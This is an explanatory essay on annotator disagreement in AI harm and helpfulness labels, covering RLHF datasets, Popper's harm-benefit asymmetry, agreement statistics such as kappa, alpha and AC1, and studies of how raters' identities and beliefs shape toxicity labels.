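# Do people agree more about harm than about helpfulness? What annotator disagreement shows about specifying harm

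## What raters are asked, and the claim that harm is easier to agree on

Companies that build conversational AI systems pay people, called raters, annotators or crowdworkers, to read and judge what those systems write. Among other judgments, raters give harm labels and helpfulness labels. A harm label is a rater's judgment that an item is toxic, offensive, unsafe or harmful, in the sense given by the study's instructions. A helpfulness label is a rater's judgment of how well a response serves the request. Raters disagree about both, and the amount of disagreement bears on how much anyone must know about human values before they can write down what an AI system should avoid doing. If people largely agree about harm but disagree about what is good, harm looks easier to define.

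Developers want these labels because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to turn into rules. First, a rater chats with a model and picks one of two responses at each turn. Second, the developers train another model, the preference model (or reward model), to predict those picks by scoring each response. If two scores differ by Δ, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), which is 50 percent for equal scores and about 73 percent for a difference of one. Third, the developers train the assistant to produce responses that score highly. The scores therefore reflect whatever the raters took "harmful"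 to mean, including their disagreements.

The raters in such projects are unrepresentative of people in general. Bai and colleagues hired US-based workers through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and others through the freelance site Upwork. When they reviewed their workforce, roughly twenty people had produced about 80 percent of the data. They chose whom to keep by spot-checking the quality and variety of people's writing, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. They did not filter workers by whether they agreed with the others. For *BeaverTails*, a dataset from Peking University, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) used more than seventy raters, all with at least a college-level education and good English, and a quality-control department reviewed their work.

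### How harm and helpfulness became separate labels

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic defined an AI system as aligned with human values if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They briefly described a helpful assistant as one that clearly tries to do the task or answer the question, so long as this isn't harmful. A harmless one does not offend or discriminate, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care with sensitive advice. They added that what counts as harmful, and how harmful it is, will vary across people, cultures and contexts of use.

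Askell and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that helpfulness and harmlessness reduce to each other if being harmed is never in a person's best interest and failing to do what is in a person's best interest always harms them. A perfectly harmless assistant would then have to be perfectly helpful, since every benefit it withheld would count as a harm. They kept the two criteria separate because they found it "practically easier" to distinguish active harm from a withheld benefit. The ordinary harm label therefore leaves out harm by omission, partly because of a decision about how to use the word.

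Within months, Bai and colleagues used the separation to collect data through two different tasks. For helpfulness, raters asked a model for advice, information or a piece of writing, and at each turn chose the response that was more helpful and honest. For harm, raters tried to provoke the model into bad behavior, known as red-teaming, and chose the more harmful response, which moved the conversation further toward harm. The three batches of data contain about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm. Neither task defined helpfulness or harm. The stated aim was to test a training method, not to prescribe what the words mean, so raters mostly relied on their own understanding, with one firm hint that lying isn't helpful.

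Bai and colleagues found that the helpfulness and harmlessness labels conflicted. Preference models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance when tested on the other, though models trained on a mixture could learn both. Anthropic then treated the two qualities differently. *Constitutional AI* (2022) started with assistants trained only on human helpfulness labels and used AI feedback to make them harmless. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) still treats helpfulness and harmlessness as competing objectives.

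The two tasks of 2022 used different conversations, so they cannot show how the same people judge the same response for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Ji and colleagues collected both judgments on the same responses. They took provocative questions from earlier red-teaming data and had a small language model write several answers to each. Raters first labeled each question-answer pair as safe or unsafe, then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The larger release of the dataset covers 16,851 questions, and an average of 3.34 raters labeled each pair, so we can count how often they agreed.

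### One response alone, or two side by side

The two stages in *BeaverTails* require different kinds of judgment. The safe-or-unsafe label is an absolute rating, which means the rater judges one item on its own. The rater reads a question and its answer and checks the pair against fourteen categories of harm, which range from terrorism and child abuse to "Non-Violent Unethical Behavior" and "Controversial Topics, Politics". The rater labels the pair safe only if they find no risk in any category.

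In a comparative judgment, a rater chooses the better of two or more responses on some criterion. *Safe RLHF* (2023), a companion project to *BeaverTails*, gives the example of two answers to a question about how to become a serial killer. Answer B wins on helpfulness because it follows the instruction more completely and is better structured, but answer A wins on harmlessness. Raters judge each criterion independently, so they rank the same two answers in opposite orders.

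Raters need a threshold to give an absolute rating, such as safe or unsafe, but not to compare two responses. Two raters could put ten responses in the same order from mildest to worst, yet one might call everything from the fourth response onward unsafe and the other everything from the eighth. They would agree on every comparison but disagree on four of the ten labels. Conversely, two raters might both call a pair of responses unsafe but disagree about which is worse. High agreement in one format therefore doesn't guarantee high agreement in the other, even when the raters' values stay the same.

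In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited about 4,200 conversations from Anthropic's published comparisons. In each, a rater's choice had marked one response as harmless, and the auditors judged that response by itself. In 43.7 percent of cases it was still harmful and had been chosen only because the alternative was worse. Another 44.5 percent were harmless because the model had failed to answer, for instance by repeating the question or producing a string of symbols. Only 11.8 percent were what one would hope for, a refusal on safety grounds or an explanation of why the subject was harmful. The exact shares depend on the auditors' judgment, but the gap between "less harmful" and "harmless" is too wide to be explained by a few close calls.

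In *BeaverTails*, the harmlessness ranking also depended on the safety labels from the first stage. The raters who ranked answers could see these labels, and a fixed rule placed every safe answer above every unsafe one, so raters could choose the order only among answers with the same label. The helpfulness ranking had no such rule, and no earlier stage labeled answers as helpful or unhelpful.

The helpfulness ranking measures how well a response serves the request, judged by its quality, clarity and relevance, regardless of whether the user or anyone else is better off for getting it. Ji and colleagues imagine a user who asks how to synthesize methamphetamine. A detailed, step-by-step answer would count as helpful because it is accurate and thorough, but the question and answer together would count as "extremely harmful". A refusal that kept someone away from the drug might benefit them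 a great deal and would still rank low on helpfulness.

Other authors have used "helpful" to mean beneficial. The appendix by Askell and colleagues describes a helpful assistant as one that always tries to do what is in people's best interests, and by that standard the recipe is no help at all. Anyone who compares figures for "helpfulness" from different projects has to check which meaning the raters had in mind.

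### The asymmetry claim and its ancestor in Popper

The asymmetry claim is that specifying harm takes less knowledge of human values than specifying benefit. Specifying harm here means giving a definition, a list of rules or a trained classifier that sorts new cases correctly. Knowledge of human values means knowing what people care about and how they rank those things when they can't have them all. If the claim is true, developers could write down what a system must not do while leaving open most of what it would be good for the system to do.

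The philosopher Karl Popper (1948) made a political version of this claim in *Utopia and Violence*, where he argued against politicians who begin from a picture of the perfect society. He wrote that people can agree by discussion on "the most intolerable evils of our society" without great difficulty, and "much more easily" than on an ideal form of social life. His reason was that poverty, unemployment, oppression, war and disease exist now, and people who do not suffer from them meet others every day who do and can describe what it is like. Ideal goods, he argued, are known to us only from our own dreams and those of poets and prophets, so two people have little they can examine together. He advised working on concrete evils and leaving the pursuit of happiness to private effort.

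He had made the same case at greater length in an earlier book, *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. There he argued that a politician who attacks the most urgent evils one at a time can expect support from more people than one who fights for an ideal. Sufferers can judge their own condition, and other people can hardly claim that they would like to change places with them. There is no comparable test for a plan for a whole society, because almost nobody can foresee its effects. Popper also observed that reforms of single institutions are less controversial because they are less risky if they go wrong. Unlike his other reasons, this one depends on the proposal being small, so it would apply equally to a small proposal to make something good.

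Popper's claim is also narrower than the claim that raters agree more about harm than about helpfulness. He compares the worst evils, where harm is clearest, with the design of an entire society, where the good is hardest to agree on. We can't directly infer from this whether people will agree that a particular joke is offensive or disagree about whether a particular recipe is useful. The agreement he has in mind also comes after a discussion between people who are willing to learn from each other, whereas raters usually work alone and a dataset records their judgments before any discussion.

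Another asymmetry from Popper, about moral weight, often appears alongside this one. In a note to the fifth chapter of *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, he says that suffering and happiness are not morally symmetrical and that preventing suffering is more urgent than promoting happiness. Classical utilitarians such as Henry Sidgwick held the opposite view. *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism*, a short web essay on the dispute, summarizes their position as the view that a gain in happiness and an equal reduction in suffering are essentially of equal value. The asymmetry claim is compatible with either position, since a follower of Sidgwick can think that harm is far simpler to define than benefit, and someone who gives suffering absolute priority can find it very hard to say which experiences count. Popper combines the two ideas in a parenthesis of the same note, where he remarks that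 preventing suffering has little to do with "matters of taste" and promoting happiness has much to do with them. Only this remark about taste concerns how much one must know about people's values.

Writing about AI assistants, Askell and colleagues remark in an appendix that active harm is easier to distinguish from withheld benefit. This comes close to claiming that people agree more about harm than about helpfulness, but it leaves open whether they agree on what belongs in each category. Elsewhere, they call all three of their criteria at least somewhat subjective and honesty more objective than the other two, which groups harmlessness with helpfulness. Another passage comes closer to the claim. They suggest that, since nobody may be able to guarantee that a system is fully aligned, one may also want it always to avoid "certain things that most humans consider very bad". This makes sense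 only if one can list such things before fully capturing human values.

### The argument from agreement

One argument for the asymmetry claim appeals to agreement among raters. The version below is a reconstruction; neither Popper nor Askell and colleagues set it out this way.

1. Raters agree more about harm than about helpfulness.
2. The difference lies in what the raters judge, and not in the question format, the sample or the instructions.
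3. Higher agreement shows less dependence on contested values.
4. What depends less on contested values needs less value knowledge to specify.

The argument's conclusion is that harm can be specified with less knowledge of human values than benefit can. But premise 1 is about helpfulness, not benefit, so anyone making the argument must also assume that helpfulness labels are a fair stand-in for judgments of benefit.

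Premise 1 is a claim about measured rates, so it has to refer to a particular agreement statistic. Premise 2 is that a gap in agreement between harm and helpfulness would remain if raters judged the same material and answered the same type of question for both. It is needed because studies seldom vary only one thing. Bai and colleagues collected harm labels from conversations in which people were trying to make a model misbehave, and helpfulness labels from conversations about ordinary tasks. *BeaverTails* uses the same questions and answers for both, but its safety label is a yes-or-no judgment based on fourteen written categories, while its helpfulness ranking orders answers by general quality.

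Premise 3 moves the argument from labels to values. A value is contested here if people reject it or rank it differently against other values. Suppose two raters hold opposite views on drug policy but both mark the methamphetamine recipe unsafe. Under premise 3, their agreement is a sign that the label does not depend on the policy dispute. This inference requires setting aside other explanations for the agreement, such as the raters applying the same written rule or having had similar upbringings.

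Premise 4 then links disagreement to what the author of a definition doesn't know. When people's values differ, the author has to find out who holds which value and decide whose should count when they conflict. The author can skip this work when people agree, but still has to know the values they share. Premise 4 relies on the assumption that this remaining knowledge is small enough, or common enough, to make harm easier to specify than helpfulness.

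## What an agreement rate measures

Whether raters agree more about harm than about helpfulness (premise 1) can depend on the statistic used. The simplest is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same label. If two raters label 1,000 responses as harmful or safe and match on 900, their raw agreement is 90 percent.

It is hard to tell from this figure alone whether the raters saw the same things in the responses. Two people tossing coins would match on about 500. But if each rater, without reading anything, labeled 60 responses picked at random "harmful" and the other 940 "safe", they would match on about 887, because 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8872. So 90 percent agreement is only slightly more than raters could reach without reading the responses.

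Chance-corrected agreement takes account of this. Most of the statistics in use have the same form, where p_o is the observed (raw) agreement and p_e is the agreement one would expect by chance:

(p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The result is 1 when raters always match, 0 when they match as often as chance predicts, and negative when they match less often. The statistics differ in how they calculate p_e, and the difference is very large for rare labels.

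### Kappa, alpha and AC1

Cohen's kappa is for two raters. If one rater marks a share a of the responses harmful and the other marks a share b, two unrelated sets of labels would match with probability

p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics for language research, explains that two raters who both heavily favor one label will often match by chance. Kappa lowers their score to account for this.

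Fleiss's kappa handles any number of raters. For each response, it takes the share of rater pairs whose labels match. If two raters say "harmful" and a third says "safe", one of the three pairs matches, so the response scores one third. The average score over all responses is p_o. To get p_e, Fleiss pools everyone's labels, finds the share p that are "harmful", and computes p² + (1 − p)². *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) warns against calling this pooled version Cohen's kappa, which keeps the two raters' shares separate. The two versions give the same value when both raters use "harmful" equally often.

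*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha in terms of disagreement instead, as 1 − D_o/D_e. Here D_o measures how much the raters actually disagreed, and D_e how much they would disagree if their labels were unrelated. Alpha can be calculated even when labels are missing, which is useful when each rater sees only part of a dataset. The researcher can also set how far apart two labels are, so that "mildly harmful" against "extremely harmful" counts as a bigger disagreement than "mildly" against "moderately". For yes-or-no labels and a large sample, alpha nearly equals Fleiss's kappa.

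Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed a statistic called AC1 with a different account of chance. On his account a rater either knows the right label or guesses, and two raters agree by chance only if at least one of them is guessing. A guess between two labels produces a match half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly they spread their labels, using 4p(1 − p). That quantity is 1 when half the labels are "harmful" and close to 0 when almost none are. Half of it gives

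p_e = 2p(1 − p)

With two labels, Gwet's and Fleiss's values for expected agreement (p_e) always add to 1. As harmful responses become rarer, Fleiss's value rises toward 1 and Gwet's falls toward 0. A later version of Gwet's coefficient, AC2, counts nearby ratings on a scale as partial agreement.

### The same 900 matches, in two samples

In a hypothetical example, the same two raters judge two samples of 1,000 responses and agree on 900 in each. About half the responses in the balanced sample are harmful, but very few are in the skewed sample, which is closer to what an assistant produces in ordinary use.

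| | Balanced | Skewed |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say harmful | 450 | 10 |
| Both raters say safe | 450 | 890 |
| Only the first says harmful | 50 | 50 |
| Only the second says harmful | 50 | 50 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| p_e for kappa | 0.500 | 0.887 |
| p_e for AC1 | 0.500 | 0.113 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Agreement on "harmful" | 90% | 17% |
| Agreement on "safe" | 90% | 95% |

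In the balanced sample, each rater marks 500 responses harmful, both versions of p_e are 0.5, and both statistics equal (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.80. In the skewed sample, each rater marks 60 responses harmful. Kappa falls to (0.9 − 0.8872)/0.1128, or about 0.11, and AC1 rises to (0.9 − 0.1128)/0.8872, or about 0.89.

The last two rows of the table help explain how the same labels can look both bad and good. In the skewed sample, one rater marked 60 responses harmful, and the other rater marked only 10 of those harmful (17 percent). Of the 940 responses that the first rater marked safe, the second also marked 890 safe (95 percent). So 890 of the 900 matches are agreements that a response is safe. The raters mostly marked different responses as harmful, which is probably not what someone would imagine on reading "90 percent agreement on harm." Even their 95 percent agreement on safe responses is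 barely above the 94 percent that random labeling in the same proportions would have produced.

Statisticians call the combination of high raw agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox, and many treat it as a defect in kappa. Gwet explains it by showing that when two raters are as accurate on harmful responses as on safe ones, prevalence affects their kappa but not their raw agreement. Two raters who are each right 95 percent of the time will match on 90.5 percent of any sample, but by his formula their kappa is 0.81 when half the responses are harmful, 0.45 when 5 percent are, and 0.14 when 1 percent are.

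Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) encountered the problem in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, where three people classified 57 clinical trials. Raw agreement on whether each trial had randomized individuals or whole communities was 84 percent, but kappa was 0.042 and AC1 was 0.881. Kappa was 0.735 and AC1 was 0.750 on a quality score that split the trials more evenly. They concluded that using AC1 might always be appropriate.

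That advice is doubtful for harm labels because Gwet assumes that raters either know the right label or guess. His table of possible outcomes has zeros in the cells for two raters who are both certain but disagree. Yet two people labeling a joke for harm can easily both understand it perfectly and be quite sure of opposite verdicts. Contested values would produce this kind of disagreement, and AC1's correction for chance does not account for it. *Multi-Label Agreement* reports a related objection from the statisticians Vach and Gerke, who argue that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model and does not repair the original measure.

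Kappa is closer to what the asymmetry claim needs, because a definition of harm has to pick out the harmful cases, and kappa is low when raters don't pick out the same ones. But when harm is rare, kappa depends on very few cases. If both raters had marked as harmful ten of the hundred split responses in the skewed sample, five that each rater alone had marked, raw agreement would have risen by one point, to 91 percent, and kappa would have more than doubled, to 0.26. In the study of clinical trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for the kappa of 0.042 ran from −1 to 1. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample, which is an advantage in small, skewed samples.

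The safest practice is to report agreement on each label separately. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, a paper on extending Fleiss's kappa, advises checking each category because a single overall figure can hide a category on which raters agree poorly.

### What prevalence does to published figures

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether AI assistants know when to set aside a preference they have stored about a user. Two raters first checked a sample of 400 test situations, each with a request. One question was whether the request was natural and answerable. One rater accepted 397 requests and the other 394, and they rejected none of the same ones. Their raw agreement was 97.75 percent, but chance agreement at those rates is 97.77 percent, so kappa was −0.010. AC1 for the same labels would be about 0.98.

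The same two raters also judged whether the stored preference applied in each situation, and the benchmark was designed so that the answer was "yes" in about half the cases. Raw agreement was 99.25 percent, only a point and a half higher, and kappa was 0.985. These questions aren't about harm, but a safety dataset in which nearly every response is harmless could produce figures like the first set. Lu and colleagues rightly conclude from these figures that agreement on the dominant category "does not establish agreement on the exceptions".

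An audit of harm labels gives a less extreme result. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, had two people label 1,050 pairs of prompts and responses, 150 from each of seven language models. The raters decided whether each response complied with a malicious intent. Raw agreement was 92.57 percent and kappa was 0.664. One rater marked 161 responses harmful and the other marked 103. These figures imply that both raters marked 93 responses harmful and 879 safe, while the first rater alone marked 68 harmful and the second alone marked 10. Agreement was therefore about 96 percent on "safe" and about 70 percent on "harmful". The figure for "harmful" is well below the raw agreement but far above the 17 percent in the skewed example.

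In most of the remaining disagreements, the first rater called a response harmful and the second did not. The first rater marked 90 percent of the responses that the second had called harmful, but the second marked only 58 percent of those that the first had. Given how many responses each rater marked in total, at least 58 of the 78 disagreements were unavoidable. This pattern would be expected if the two raters ranked responses in much the same order but used different thresholds for harm. The labels alone can't prove this, since neither rater recorded how harmful a response was. Mishra and colleagues also report a PABAK statistic of 0.851. With two labels, PABAK is twice the raw agreement rate minus one, so it doesn't measure agreement on harmful responses in particular.

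Prevalence doesn't explain every gap. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, had people write 726 prompts intended to provoke four AI models into harmful responses. Seventeen raters then scored the 2,904 responses on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful", without knowing which model had written them. Alpha was 0.799 over all the responses but varied widely between models.

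| Model rated | Responses rated harmful | Alpha | Alpha if only prevalence differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 11% | 0.534 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 0.818 | 0.71 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 39% | 0.794 | (starting point) |
| Pixtral 12B | 62% | 0.689 | 0.79 |

The last column is a rough check. It shows what alpha would be for the other three models if the models differed only in how many of their responses were harmful, calculated from the alpha for Qwen with Gwet's formula for equally accurate raters. The formula is for yes-or-no labels, and the study used a scale, so only large gaps are meaningful. Differences in prevalence would explain much of the low alpha for Claude. But they would put GPT-4o well below Qwen, and agreement was highest for GPT-4o. They would also give Pixtral and Qwen the same alpha, since their shares of harmful responses, 62 and 39 percent, are about equally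 far from one half, but the alpha for Pixtral was a tenth lower.

Van Doren and Ford point to other causes. Claude often refused outright, and in their charts of disagreement they coded such refusals as a separate level below "not at all harmful". More than half the disagreements about Claude were between these two levels. If the alpha calculation used the same coding, Claude's alpha was low partly because raters disagreed about whether a harmless reply counted as a refusal, which isn't a disagreement about harm. With Pixtral, a notable share of the disagreements were at the top of the scale, where raters were judging how severe a harm was. The two low alphas therefore seem to have different causes, and only Pixtral's clearly involves people's views of harm.

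### Options, near-misses and borderline cases

The number of answer options also changes the rate. Two people guessing at random match half the time with two options and a fifth of the time with five. Bennett's S, an old statistic that James describes, corrects only for the number of options, by assuming that chance spreads labels evenly over them. Raw agreement of 80 percent gives an S of 0.60 with two options and 0.75 with five.

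More options also give raters more ways to differ. In *PairPref*, raters saw four candidate replies for each situation and selected every one they found acceptable. They agreed 87.72 percent of the time on individual replies and selected exactly the same set 62.0 percent of the time. Both figures describe the same judgments, except that the higher one leaves out a handful of uncertain cases. Similarly, two raters could agree that a *BeaverTails* answer is unsafe but disagree about which of the fourteen categories of harm it falls into, and researchers have to choose whether to count that as a disagreement.

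When people rate something on a scale, researchers have to decide whether a near-miss counts as a disagreement. Ordinary kappa treats a split between "mildly harmful" and "moderately harmful" the same as one between "not at all harmful" and "extremely harmful". Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near-misses. On a five-point scale, a one-point difference gets three quarters of full credit under linear weights and fifteen sixteenths under quadratic weights. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters scored how easy it is to obtain and run AI models for analyzing maps and satellite images. All their disagreements on that question were between the second and third levels. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.912, and unweighted kappa was lower.

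Partial credit doesn't remove the prevalence problem. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two people rated the form of AI-written legal summaries. They gave the same score 78.6 percent of the time and were never more than one point apart, but weighted kappa was −0.11 because nearly all the scores fell in one category. The choice of statistic can matter even more than the weights. For the ratings of German fact-checks in *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), most pairs of total scores were within a point of each other. Alpha averaged 0.157, which would suggest that the two raters hardly agreed, while AC2 averaged 0.764, which would suggest that they agreed rather well. Harm ratings of mostly harmless responses cluster in the same way, so it matters that some developers, including Meta for its Llama 2 models, have reported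 Gwet's statistic.

Agreement also depends on how many of the cases are easy. Suppose raters agree on 99 percent of clear cases and 60 percent of borderline ones. Their raw agreement is about 95 percent in a sample with nine clear cases for every borderline one, but about 80 percent if half the cases are borderline, even though the raters and their values are the same. Poverty and war, Popper's examples of evils that people can agree on, would make a sample of clear cases, while PluriHarms deliberately uses borderline prompts.

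In their audit, Mishra and colleagues had two sets of labels, one for whether the prompt was malicious and one, from an AI judge, for whether the response was harmful. The labels matched on 62.8 percent of the 1,050 audited prompt-response pairs, with a kappa of 0.27. On the full collection of 41,944 pairs, they matched 50.5 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.06. Each set of labels came from the same source in both comparisons, but the mix of cases differed. The judge had marked 15.5 percent of the audited responses harmful but only 3.7 percent of the full collection. The human raters' kappa of 0.664 also comes from the audited pairs and could well be different on the full collection.

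### Comparing a rate for harm with a rate for helpfulness

Two agreement rates can be compared only if they use the same statistic, with the same formula for chance agreement. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems support people in crisis, computes AC1 the same way for its clinicians and for the panel it compares with them. It also reports kappa, and on the one dimension where the labels were almost balanced, the two statistics were nearly equal (0.614 and 0.623). Elsewhere they can differ widely, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* states that values of kappa and AC1 cannot be compared.

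The verbal grades that often accompany these numbers don't help. In the best-known set, from the statisticians Landis and Koch, kappas up to 0.20 are "slight" and those above 0.80 are "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* mentions that Landis and Koch acknowledged the cut-offs were arbitrary. They also devised them for kappa. In the skewed sample, agreement on the same labels would be "slight" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

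The two rates must also come from questions that have the same number of options and treat near-misses the same way, and from samples with a similar mix of clear and borderline cases. Prevalence should be similar too, which is difficult because harmful responses are rare in ordinary use. A researcher can add harmful responses until they make up half the sample, but the added ones may be unusually blatant, which would make the mix of cases atypical. The researcher can avoid this by keeping the original sample and reporting agreement separately for each label, provided the sample contains enough harmful responses to measure agreement on them.

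Harm and helpfulness labels often fail these conditions. Suppose raters label single responses as harmful or safe, with the same results as in the skewed sample. They then choose the more helpful of two responses shown in random order, and their choices match 70 percent of the time. Each rater picks the first response about half the time, so kappa and AC1 are both 0.40 for helpfulness. Raw agreement is higher for harm (90 percent against 70), as is AC1 (0.89 against 0.40), but kappa is higher for helpfulness (0.40 against 0.11). Premise 1 is therefore true by raw agreement and AC1 but false by kappa.

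## How raters' identity and beliefs shape labels of toxic language

Much of the research on disagreement about harm concerns online comments. Raters label a comment as toxic, offensive or racist, and companies use such labels to train moderation software. In several of these studies, researchers also record raters' identities and beliefs to test whether disagreement is related to race, politics or nationality. These studies are relevant to premise 1 because offensive language is a large part of what developers ask raters to mark as harmful.

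### How often raters disagree

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked 17,280 people in the United States each to rate 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the forum 4chan. Ratings ran from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic" on a five-point scale. Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments, and all five gave the same rating on only 15 percent.

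Two features of the study make the disagreement look worse than it is. First, unanimity among five people on a five-point scale is hard to reach. If each rater independently gave a comment its most common rating 70 percent of the time, all five would do so on only about 17 percent of comments. Second, Kumar and colleagues looked for comments that would divide people. In a pilot, they sorted comments by their score on the Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. Agreement was 90 percent for the lowest-scoring comments and about 65 percent in parts of the range between 0.5 and 0.8. They then took 60 percent of the final collection from scores between 0.4 and 0.8. Still, agreement in the pilot was only 80 percent for the highest-scoring comments, so people agreed more about the mildest comments than about the ones most likely to be toxic.

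Raters who found a comment at least slightly toxic also ticked which of five categories applied: insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexual harassment. Among comments that all five raters considered toxic, they ticked identical categories on just 0.4 percent. Exact matches should be rare because there are 31 ways to tick at least one of five boxes, but chance-corrected agreement on the categories was also low, with a median kappa of 0.10. People often agreed that a comment was toxic without agreeing why, which makes it harder to turn their labels into a rule.

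The participants also disagreed about whether comments should be removed. About 30 percent would not have removed any from the internet, and a tenth of that group had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic".

Low agreement can also come from careless work. In *MetaHarm*, Jo and Wojcieszak (2025) had three crowdworkers label each of 19,422 YouTube videos as harmful or harmless and pick the kinds of harm from a list of six, which included misinformation, clickbait, and hate and harassment. Alpha for a sample of these labels was 0.21. Ten communication and media students trained by the researchers agreed 88 percent of the time on whether a video was harmful. Unlike alpha, that figure is not corrected for chance, so the gap between the two groups is smaller than it seems. Of the videos they could label, the students marked about 82 percent as harmful, so chance alone would have produced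 about 71 percent agreement. Corrected for chance, their agreement is roughly 0.6.

Jo and Wojcieszak link the crowdworkers' low alpha of 0.21 to the limited reliability of Mechanical Turk workers, and other figures support this explanation. The median worker finished 25 videos in about 18 minutes, or 44 seconds per video. The crowdworkers' majority verdicts scored 0.52 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect match with the students. Some workers may have sincerely rejected the researchers' list of harms, which includes videos of people playing online games. But the low alpha is weak evidence that people's values differ about harm, because hasty viewing could also produce it.

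The students' labels are more informative because the students had all studied the same definitions. Even after this training, their agreement ranged from 87 percent for addictive harms, such as gambling and drug promotion, to 59 percent for hate and harassment, the category closest to offensive speech.

### Beliefs about race, politics and free speech

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied who gives which labels. In their first study, 641 people in the United States rated how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were. Five posts expressed anti-Black views without swearing. Five were everyday messages in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. The other five contained swearing that didn't refer to any social group. The researchers left offensiveness and racism undefined because they wanted people's own perceptions.

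The raters then answered questions about their attitudes. One scale measured racist beliefs, meaning denial of racial inequality or resentment toward minorities. Another measured support for leaving all speech, including hateful speech, unrestricted. The table gives correlations between some of these attitudes and the ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. A dash means the researchers found no significant association.

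| Rater's attitude | Anti-Black posts rated offensive | Anti-Black posts rated racist | African American English rated racist | Swearing rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Support for unrestricted speech | −0.39 | −0.47 | – | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
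| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for. Racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in people's average ratings of how racist the anti-Black posts were, but less than one percent for the posts in African American English. No attitude was significantly associated with how offensive people found those posts.

The strongest correlations arise partly because the questionnaire and the labeling task measure the same opinion. One of the anti-Black posts claims that racism against Black people "isn't that big of a deal". A rater who denied racial inequality in the questionnaire probably agrees, and people seldom call their own opinions racist. This overlap makes the correlations less surprising, but it doesn't help the argument from agreement, because a label that depends on whether the rater shares the post's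 opinion depends directly on a contested value.

Raters' race mattered much less. Black raters rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white raters rated them 3.59, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found these posts. Sap and colleagues had also expected white raters to find African American English more offensive than Black raters did, but they found no significant difference.

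Their second study was closer to how developers collect labels, with many posts and few raters for each. Its 173 raters judged 571 posts from existing datasets, and some of the posts contained slurs or swearing. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters judged each post. People with stronger racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist. Support for unrestricted speech had only a borderline association with lower ratings of racism, and political leaning had none. But conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did, and supporters of unrestricted speech rated them as more racist.

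Raters differ in more than their thresholds for calling a post racist. In the first study, people with stronger racist beliefs gave lower ratings to anti-Black posts and slightly higher ones to African American English. If they had only needed stronger language before calling a post racist, they would have given lower ratings to every kind of post. Instead, they ranked the posts in a different order, so adjusting for thresholds cannot remove the disagreement.

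Opposite differences between groups can also cancel out when a sample mixes different kinds of comments. This may be why Kumar and colleagues found that conservatives and liberals were about equally likely to call a comment toxic. The comments in their study came from general discussion on three sites, where conservatives might object more than liberals to swearing but less to remarks about race.

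Other characteristics did matter in that study. Kumar and colleagues report odds ratios, which compare the odds of calling a comment toxic between people who are alike in all the other recorded ways. The ratio was 1.84 for people to whom religion was very important, compared with those to whom it was not important, and 1.64 for people who identified as LGBTQ+, compared with those who did not. If a rater who did not identify as LGBTQ+ would call 30 percent of comments toxic, an otherwise similar rater who did would call about 41 percent toxic. The odds were 1.48 times as high for people who had been the target of toxic comments, but 0.78 times as high for those who had witnessed such comments, perhaps because they had become used to them. Men and women did not differ significantly.

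### Raters from the groups a comment is about

Developers might want members of a group to label the comments that mention it, if members understand insults against the group better than outsiders do. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) tested whether group members' labels differ from other people's. They assembled three pools of raters in the United States: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five raters from each pool labeled each of 25,500 comments from a defunct platform for discussing the news. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third mentioned neither.

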